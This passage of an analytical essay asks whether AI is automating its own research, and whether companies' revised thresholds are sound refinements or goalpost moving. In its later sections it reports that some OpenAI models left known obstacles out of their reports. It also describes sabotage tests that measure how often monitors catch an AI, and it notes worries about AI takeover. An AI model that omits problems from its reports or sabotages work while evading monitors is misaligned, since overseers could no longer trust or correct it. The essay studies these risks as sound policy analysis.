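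The company could instead act on weaker evidence, such as a model scoring at least 4 points above the old trend. It would then have an even chance of catching the doubling at the first release, but it would also have a false alarm in about half of all ordinary years.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how misleading one model can be. It scored about 161 in April 2026, roughly 8 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. The old trend of 15.7 points a year would have added fewer than 3 in that time. If the new trend starts at Opus 4.6, Anthropic's progress had become 4.28 times as fast, according to the essay *Over eight months of progress in two*. Todd thought a single data point should hardly change the best guess about the trend. By November, with several more models and a trend starting in October 2025, METR's estimate was 1.9 times. Someone who raised the alarm in April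 would have been right that Anthropic had sped up but would have overstated the speedup by about a factor of two.

It is harder still to tell whether progress will keep accelerating, which Anthropic's policy now also requires. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. On three of the measures, progress had sped up around the time that companies introduced reasoning models in 2024. Two separate straight lines, the second two to three times as steep as the first, fitted best. But several other curves did nearly as well, so the paper could not settle on a growth rate, even more than a year after the speedup. It found no speedup on the fourth measure, though it had only about a year of scores from before the change.

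### Acting on a forecast

A company can avoid the wait by acting on what it expects, as Anthropic did when it based its November determination on future models. Companies have good evidence for such forecasts because they know, often months before a model exists, how their latest ideas performed in small trials and how much computing the next training run will use.

Outsiders have none of this, and there isn't yet a result for anyone to examine. A company can choose modest assumptions to justify continuing, or bold ones to impress investors. If a company forecasts a doubling, slows down because of it and never reaches the doubling, critics will also call the forecast a false alarm, even though it worked.

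One remedy would be to give the forecasts to an independent evaluator before each training run ends and compare them with the results afterwards. Several forecasts that were all too low would be a reason to distrust the next one. This wouldn't help with the first alarm, because there would be no earlier forecasts to check. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in could hold the forecasts, and McCandlish has argued that reviewers with more access understand the situation more clearly, according to ETV Bharat.

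### Watching the research instead of the results

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics of how much AI research AI is doing, how fast progress is and whether people can still oversee it. They acknowledge that many of these are lagging indicators too, because they record automation that has already happened. Some should still move before benchmark scores do. For example, time records from March show how researchers worked that month, but the model they were working on may not come out until August.

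| Indicator | What would suggest more automation | Who could check it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | More hours directing and reviewing AI, fewer writing code or running experiments | The company, with tracking software that outsiders could build | Misses thinking away from the screen; changes when priorities change |
| Division of computing | More chips running research agents relative to chips serving customers | The company; governments, through confidential reports; outsiders only roughly | More efficient models need fewer chips for the same work |
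| Computing as a share of research spending | A rising share | The company's accountants; governments, confidentially | Also rises with bigger training runs, dearer chips or waste |
| Number of researchers | A falling number | Outsiders, partly from sites such as LinkedIn | May hold steady or rise until AI can do the last human task |
| Share of work that AI leads | A rising share | The company; no standard method exists | AI rates the work of AI |
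| AI's part in major decisions | People adopt AI recommendations with little change | The company, through a short survey at each approval | Staff may play down AI's role |
| What AI may do without approval | AI may start large training runs or change production code | Auditors, from the company's list of permissions | Practice may be looser than the list |

The spending measure is the easiest to calculate, but it is also the easiest to misread. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on computing for research and $1 billion on everything else, so computing is 75% of the total. If it spends $9 billion on computing the next year and other spending stays at $1 billion, the share rises to 90%. The extra $6 billion might have paid for thousands of research agents or for one enormous training run, and only the measure in the second row of the table would show which. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in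 the share of computing used to run coding AI is this more useful kind of evidence.

Staff surveys are also on the list because they are cheap to run. But Infobae reports that METR gave Anthropic's Slack polls very little weight, partly because employees put little effort into their answers.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. Anthropic has published a similar measure. Business Today reports that in one week in July, safety work received about 12% of the computing used for AI-driven research, twice its share of all research computing.

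None of these numbers comes with a level at which somebody should act. Choosing one is hard because the last step of automation may matter far more than the ones before it. If AI does 95% of the work and people do 5%, research can go at most 20 times faster under Amdahl's law. When AI takes over the remaining 5%, that limit disappears, but the automated share rises only from 95% to 100%. Chan and colleagues give high-level research direction as an example of such a final bottleneck. They also warn that companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that outside groups check the figures and that governments collect the most sensitive ones in confidence.

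So far there is little data to check. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI companies have automated, the computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. Anthropic's automation index covers part of the share of research automated, using its own method.

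The third would come closest to measuring the feedback loop. A company could record who proposed each change to its training method, then train small models without that change to measure its contribution. If AI had proposed ten of 40 changes and those ten produced 60% of the gain, its ideas would matter more than the count suggests. An evaluator with access to the experiment logs could check the calculations. It would be harder to decide who deserves credit for a change, since a researcher's question often prompts the AI's idea, and a company could assign credit whichever way suited it.

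Another approach is to monitor particular activities instead of the overall rate of progress. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes naming the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to shift chips and staff to spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer. This approach avoids having to estimate how fast research would progress without AI. But regulators would have to identify the dangerous activities in advance, and a company could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work.

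### Testing whether people still understand the work

A company could also stop, regardless of speed, because its staff no longer understand what they are building. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks "at raw code anymore". Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield quote him in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* and propose a test with consequences.

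Independent auditors would work inside the company and choose a piece of research, such as a change to the training method. They would study the code, experiments and records, then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. It would last perhaps 90 minutes and resemble a doctoral oral exam. The staff would explain how their design works, why they chose it, how it fails and what the results showed. They could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. Each important part would need at least one person who understood it in depth. They would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can do that well.

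Whoever directed the work would be accountable for all of it, even if hundreds of agents had done it. If the team failed an audit, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work, including internal releases, until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release systems. To discourage cramming, the auditors would grade what people understood when they approved the work. The company could not punish individuals for a bad result.

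A company wouldn't need to audit every project. If a fraction f of its projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits catch at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When 25% of projects would fail, 17 audits catch at least one 99% of the time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield consider 17 audits a modest number for three months, so this alarm could go off much sooner than one that waits for three to eight model releases. But a single failure wouldn't show how widespread the problem is, because 17 audits would still catch at least one 58% of the time if only 5% of projects would fail. To tell a few careless teams from a general collapse, auditors would have to count the failures, which would average about one at the 5% rate and four at the 25% rate.

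The proposal also has weaknesses that its inventors acknowledge. There are few qualified auditors, and those who depend on a company for money or access may be reluctant to fail it. Companies might gradually weaken the rules under competitive pressure. Nobody has tried the audits at a frontier company, and the first pilot would not require the company to restrict anything.

A researcher who learned about a project from the model's own summary might explain it fluently and be wrong, and OpenAI found that its newest models were more likely than their predecessor to leave known obstacles out of their reports. The auditors would read the code and logs themselves, which should catch some of these errors, though they may also use AI to navigate the material. The audits would detect a loss of understanding, which may or may not come with a dangerous acceleration, so a team could pass every audit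 while progressing at five times its old speed.

People can lose control of AI research even if they still understand it. Sarma and colleagues note that research agents already have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, and that anyone who compromised one could subtly influence future AI systems. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company test for this danger by instructing an AI to sabotage experiments in a sealed copy of its systems and counting how many attempts its monitors catch. An outside evaluator could run the test, and a falling catch rate would be a clear reason to slow down. A good result would be weaker evidence, because an AI following instructions may behave differently from one that hides its actions without being told to.

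Sarma and colleagues also write that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Either would be an event most people could recognize, like the one in the old warning. But outsiders would depend on the company to disclose it, and the change could also be gradual. AI might first draft ten possible projects for people to choose from, then recommend one, and eventually people might accept its recommendation nearly every time. The survey of major decisions that Chan and colleagues propose would cover these steps, but they rate its answers as highly sensitive, so the public would probably not see them.

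## Was the change a refinement or goalpost moving?

A refinement replaces a rough sign of a danger with a better measure of it, while goalpost moving changes a criterion after AI has met it, to avoid the consequences people had said would follow. In both cases, people stop treating a familiar sign as a warning, so telling the two apart requires knowing when people changed their criteria, why, and what they did next.

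### The case for refinement

Good and Yudkowsky feared a loop in which machines design better machines, and writing code is one part of designing them. Even Tegmark, who repeated the warning against teaching AI to code, described this as only the first step. Someone who followed the argument closely had no reason to expect an intelligence explosion just because AI wrote most of the code.

Stricter definitions were also in print early. Lifland and Jurkovic defined the superhuman coder in April 2025, just two months after Claude's share of Anthropic's code was in the low single digits. They expected AI to reach the top of the RE-Bench engineering tests first, in about 2026. They guessed that agents at that level could sometimes do hours of work almost alone but would need a lot of supervision on real tasks that take a person eight hours. This might make many researchers 50% more productive,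 but a shortage of chips would limit the speedup in algorithmic progress to about 15%.

OpenAI's research intern of September 2026 fits that description well, since it needed help on more than half of its longest successful tasks. If METR is right about Anthropic, the 15% figure was far too low. But Lifland and Jurkovic wrote, about a year before it happened, that AI could do a lot of coding without setting off an intelligence explosion.

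The old threshold would also have been a poor warning. If governments had agreed to halt AI development once AI wrote most of the code, they might have stopped it over a gain like the one He and colleagues found, perhaps 1.5 times as much output per developer. People would then have had good reason to ignore the next warning.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works at OpenAI, offered terms for this view in November 2026 on his site Hyperdimensional, writing for himself rather than the company. He distinguished weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Metalsmiths used iron to make more iron, railroads carried materials for new railroads, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its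 successor by itself. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Even people don't do it, he argues, because each generation leaves the next more knowledge but doesn't design better brains for its children.

Ball considers METR's assessment of Anthropic "undeniably good evidence" of weak recursion and sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers did most of the specifying, following goals that human managers set. He is probably right about the research, but METR's phrase doesn't show it, because "well-specified" describes the test problems in the index. A model could get better at those no matter who chose the research behind it. Anthropic's staff gave METR better evidence when they said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. McCandlish, in his statement in ETV Bharat, likewise understood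 METR to conclude that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

Other people had drawn a similar line before Ball. Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller goals itself. So people outside OpenAI also find the distinction sensible.

The old warning combined two fears, that people would lose control of AI research and that the research would enter runaway acceleration. Ball's distinction fits the first fear well but the second badly, because research can pass the tipping point while people still choose every experiment. Iron and railroads show that weak recursion doesn't always lead to runaway acceleration, but they don't rule it out.

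Ball accepts part of this. He thinks weak recursion could bring faster gains over the coming year than anyone has seen, and could make AI more dangerous in fields such as cryptography and biomedicine. He therefore wants outside evaluators placed in the largest companies, incident disclosure, and audits. He also supports laws everywhere to keep people in control of AI development. But he opposes a ban on using AI to build AI, partly because companies rely on AI for safety work such as monitoring other agents.

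thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, prefers a definition that includes both fears. He grants that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment. But he thinks it has clearly begun once people are increasingly out of the loop and progress is speeding up in a way that should continue for what would once have been many years of progress. Under this definition, a company that kept people in charge while its research ran away in speed would not quite qualify, so it doesn't fully solve the problem either.

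Ball's distinction benefits his employer, OpenAI, which wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Such a system would count as weak recursion however quickly it improved its successors. Ball requires people to stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact", which would exclude a supervisor who approves everything. But there is no accepted way to check whether people are actually in control, and comprehension audits, which would come closest, have not been tried.

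### The case for goalpost moving

The dates are the main evidence for goalpost moving. Anthropic removed its entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after writing that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out. It made the doubling threshold stricter in July, and METR later calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the company had been at a factor of 1.97. Pichai called the share of AI-written code meaningless after it had reached 75% at Google.

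In the June essay that reported Claude's share of its code, Anthropic also presented a scale that ends with real self-improvement, when agents design and train their own successors. On this scale, AI is far along in carrying out research and held back mainly in choosing its direction. By July, the survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) was citing the scale, so other researchers had begun to use a measure written by a company with a great deal at stake.

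Companies' obligations have also become less demanding. Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards would have applied at these thresholds, but Anthropic dropped it in the same revision that removed the entry-level researcher criterion.

Every threshold has flaws, but a company has little reason to look for them until its models get close. Then it has a strong reason to look, and it will find some, so the threshold will recede every time AI approaches it, even if each correction is sound and nobody is dishonest. Anthropic gave a good reason for its July change, which was that a company could double its pace relative to a slowing trend without any runaway progress. But this was just as true in 2024, when Anthropic first defined dramatic acceleration.

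Companies also seem to set a lower bar for claims that attract attention than for claims that would oblige them to stop. OpenAI announced its research intern without stating a pass mark, while its Critical threshold requires a superhuman research scientist or a fivefold increase in the pace of progress. Brin's remarks about the self-improvement loop and Google's safety report on Argon differ in the same way.

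*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom and points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. AI companies gain from continuing to build AI, which is a reason to raise the threshold for a halt. But they may also gain from appearing close to self-improvement, which is a reason to announce it early.

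Anthropic's declaration in November is the best evidence against the charge of goalpost moving, though critics can answer that the company had already removed the pause and no longer had much reason to avoid the threshold.

### Five tests

Outsiders can't observe motives, but they can check the following:

- Did people state the new criterion before AI met the old one? If so, it can't have been an excuse.
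- Does the criterion follow from the same causal argument? If it doesn't, people have started to measure something else.
- Did the promised response carry over? A new threshold with weaker consequences can let a company avoid what the old one required.
- Have revisions gone both ways? Honest corrections should sometimes make a milestone easier to reach or bring its date closer.
- Would the people who set the criterion accept a result against them? If no result could count against it, the criterion doesn't test anything.

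### Forecasters

The AI Futures Project published its definition of the superhuman coder when AI wrote only a small share of code. No AI had met that definition when the group replaced it in December 2025 with the automated coder, a milestone that was easier to reach. The milestones follow the old argument, because they rank AI systems by how much AI research they could take over.

The group has been less successful at measuring how far away the milestones are. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they didn't know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. This uncertainty lets a forecaster adjust a date without anyone being able to object.

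They have used that room to move dates both later and earlier. In May 2025, a month after publishing his forecast, Lifland responded to feedback by delaying his two models' median dates for the superhuman coder by two years, to 2029 and 2030. The AI Futures Project brought dates forward in its April 2026 update, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

The group also accepted a result that contradicted its own model. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues reported that even in their most aggressive forecast from August, they had put the chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by then at less than 4%. They suggested several possible reasons the model had been wrong. They had previously thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive around 2029 or later, but now all of them expected one in 2027, assuming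 nobody deliberately slowed down.

Such a large change can be reasonable. Suppose they had given a 90% chance to their old model, under which METR's finding had the 4% chance, and a 10% chance to a faster model, under which it had a 50% chance. The finding would then raise the faster model's chance from 10% to about 58%. But METR's estimate is uncertain. If METR would have reported such a figure one time in five even with the old model correct, the faster model's chance would rise only to about 22%. So the size of the change depends on how much you trust a report whose best evidence Anthropic removed. thezvi, who had expected rapid progress, worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

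METR's result was fairly easy for the AI 2027 forecasters to accept because it supported their wider warning, even though it contradicted their model. A 2029 without a superhuman AI researcher would be harder to accept. The earlier delays to their forecasts, and their own finding in August that progress was running behind AI 2027, suggest that they would probably admit it.

Forecasters can't halt anything themselves, so they can only offer advice. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They haven't weakened their recommendations as their milestones have changed.

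### Safety researchers

Yudkowsky in 2013 and Cotra in 2022 described their thresholds well before AI wrote most of the code anywhere. Both thresholds concern AI's ability to do AI research, so they also follow from the original argument. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed are harder to judge until somebody asks those who chose coding as their milestone whether AI has reached it.

Safety researchers have called for stronger action as AI has improved. In response to METR's assessment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI could take over within six to 12 months at the present pace, according to thezvi. He wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. In an essay, Cotra called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years.

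As a group, they have made revisions in both directions, though not every person has. Greenblatt lowered his odds of automated research in 2025 and then expected faster progress in 2026, while Cotra lowered the bar she had set in 2020. Yudkowsky hasn't noticeably changed his threshold, so we can't tell from his record whether he would revise it in both directions.

METR's staff have accepted unwelcome results from both sides. Most of those who worked on the Anthropic project had expected AI to have a small effect but changed their minds. In May, METR rejected much of Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Opus 4.6 but still agreed that the risk was very low, which suggests that METR isn't set on finding danger.

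It is much harder to say what would count against the general fear of an explosion. If AI wrote all the code for five more years and nothing dramatic happened, Yudkowsky could answer that it still wasn't good enough at building AI. That answer would fit what he wrote in 2013, but it means his theory rules out very little until AI can do nearly all of the research. The fizzle he described would refute the prediction, and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues could be used to check for one earlier. If companies published good data showing that each improvement in AI led to a much smaller one, and that the gap was not closing, worried researchers would have a reason to change their minds.

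### Companies

The timing supports the companies more than their critics suggest. Anthropic first defined dramatic acceleration in October 2024, four months before it released a preview of Claude Code. By April 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published the thresholds discussed here. All of these came too early to have been written to excuse AI writing most of the code. The timing looks bad for two later changes at Anthropic, the removal of the entry-level researcher criterion and the stricter wording in July.

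Anthropic's doubling threshold also fits the old argument well, and the July wording made it fit better. OpenAI's research intern and Google's use of "recursive self-improvement" do not fit it, because both describe AI that helps people.

Anthropic did not carry over the response it had promised. Its 14-day wait and training delay are real restraint, but it chose them and could end them. OpenAI kept its rule to halt at the Critical level, with an exception if a rival is careless. The wording of the thresholds has become easier in some places and harder in others, but Anthropic's duty to stop has only weakened.

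How Anthropic handles unwelcome results is less clear. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence for them. Salvaggio regards METR as close to the industry it monitors. Anthropic and METR also disagreed little in this case, since McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The August risk report was a better test, because METR thought its public version understated the speedup.

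### Sceptics

Barnett and Chollet had already argued, before AI wrote most of the code, that bottlenecks or diminishing returns would prevent an intelligence explosion. Marcus kept the programming test he set in 2022. Many of the other replies came after AI was writing most of the code, including Ball's distinction in November and the replies to Anthropic's 80% figure in June. Those replies may still be right, but their timing isn't evidence of good faith.

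The bottleneck arguments concern the same loop that Good and Yudkowsky described. Marcus's test doesn't, because AI could write programs full of bugs and still speed up AI research, as long as it found and fixed the bugs. He designed the test to measure the limits of AI in general, so this is a problem only if someone uses the test to dismiss self-improvement.

Most sceptics never promised to do anything if AI reached a milestone, so they had no promise to break. Ball is an exception because he has said which rules he supports now and what he would forbid. Few sceptics have revised their views in both directions. Hofstadter changed his mind, but only towards alarm.

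Some of their claims could be clearly refuted. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic's speedup is a delayed version of the gain OpenAI got from reasoning models in 2024. If so, Anthropic's progress should continue at about its present rate, and a second speedup without another such advance in training would be strong evidence against the explanation. Ball would presumably have to concede that strong recursion had occurred if an AI planned and built its successor without direction. But no rate of AI improvement could refute someone who says only that diminishing returns will set in eventually.

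Ball reports that other sceptics, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees speaking for themselves, complained that METR's public report lacked rigor or attributed Anthropic's gains to fast-growing spending on computing. Ball himself points to the computing companies use to run AI, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover. Anthropic could answer much of both complaints by publishing what it removed.

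| Test | Forecasters | Safety researchers | Companies | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New criterion stated before AI met the old one? | Yes | Yes for Yudkowsky and Cotra; unclear for those who chose coding as a milestone | Yes for the main thresholds; Anthropic's 2026 changes look badly timed | Yes for Barnett, Chollet and Marcus; no for Ball and many others |
| Same causal argument? | Yes, though the distance to each milestone is hard to measure | Yes | Yes for Anthropic's doubling; no for OpenAI's intern | Yes for bottlenecks; no for Marcus's test; Ball's distinction covers control better than speed |
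| Promised response carried over? | Yes, but they can only advise | Yes, and some now ask for more | No at Anthropic; OpenAI kept a halt with an exception | Most never promised one |
| Revisions both ways? | Yes | Yes as a group; Yudkowsky has hardly revised | Yes for wording; Anthropic's duty to stop only weakened | Rarely |
| Would accept a result against them? | Yes in November, when it supported their wider warning | METR has; the general fear is hard to refute early | Partly; Anthropic declared its threshold met but withheld most of the evidence | Yes for claims that make a prediction; no for undated appeals to diminishing returns |

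### Where the tests conflict

A late criterion can be better than an early one. Cunningham and colleagues published their tipping-point condition in September 2026, when Claude already wrote most of Anthropic's code, so it fails on timing. But it is closer to Yudkowsky's reactor than the superhuman coder, because it measures whether each gain leads to a larger one. If people could never adopt a new criterion after AI had passed the previous one, they would have to keep criteria based on their earliest understanding. But if late criteria are always acceptable, anyone can invent one whenever AI is close to meeting the current one. It might be fair to accept a late criterion only if the people proposing it also say what result would meet it and what should happen then. Cunningham and colleagues have done the first by requiring about 15% more research effort per index point.

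Anthropic's July wording follows the original argument more closely, but it also gives less warning because it puts the threshold nearer to a true runaway. The entry-level researcher threshold was a poor definition of recursive self-improvement, but it could have been a useful early sign. The new wording is therefore better for judging whether an intelligence explosion has begun, but worse for leaving time to prevent one.

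A company is also more likely to admit that it has crossed a threshold if the consequences are mild. Anthropic might have read its ambiguous policy more strictly in November if declaring the threshold crossed had required it to stop training. A policy with mild consequences may therefore produce more honest reports, but those reports won't protect anyone unless somebody acts on them. This is a reason to let outside evaluators decide whether a company has crossed a threshold that carries serious consequences.

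The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months. This shows that it responds to evidence, but it also means that critics always face a newer forecast than the one they meant to check. It is easier to hold Marcus and Yudkowsky to what they said because they have changed it so little, though a criterion can also stay the same because nothing has tested it. A forecaster who keeps the criterion fixed and revises only the date can respond to evidence and still be checked. The AI Futures Project has mostly done this since December 2025.
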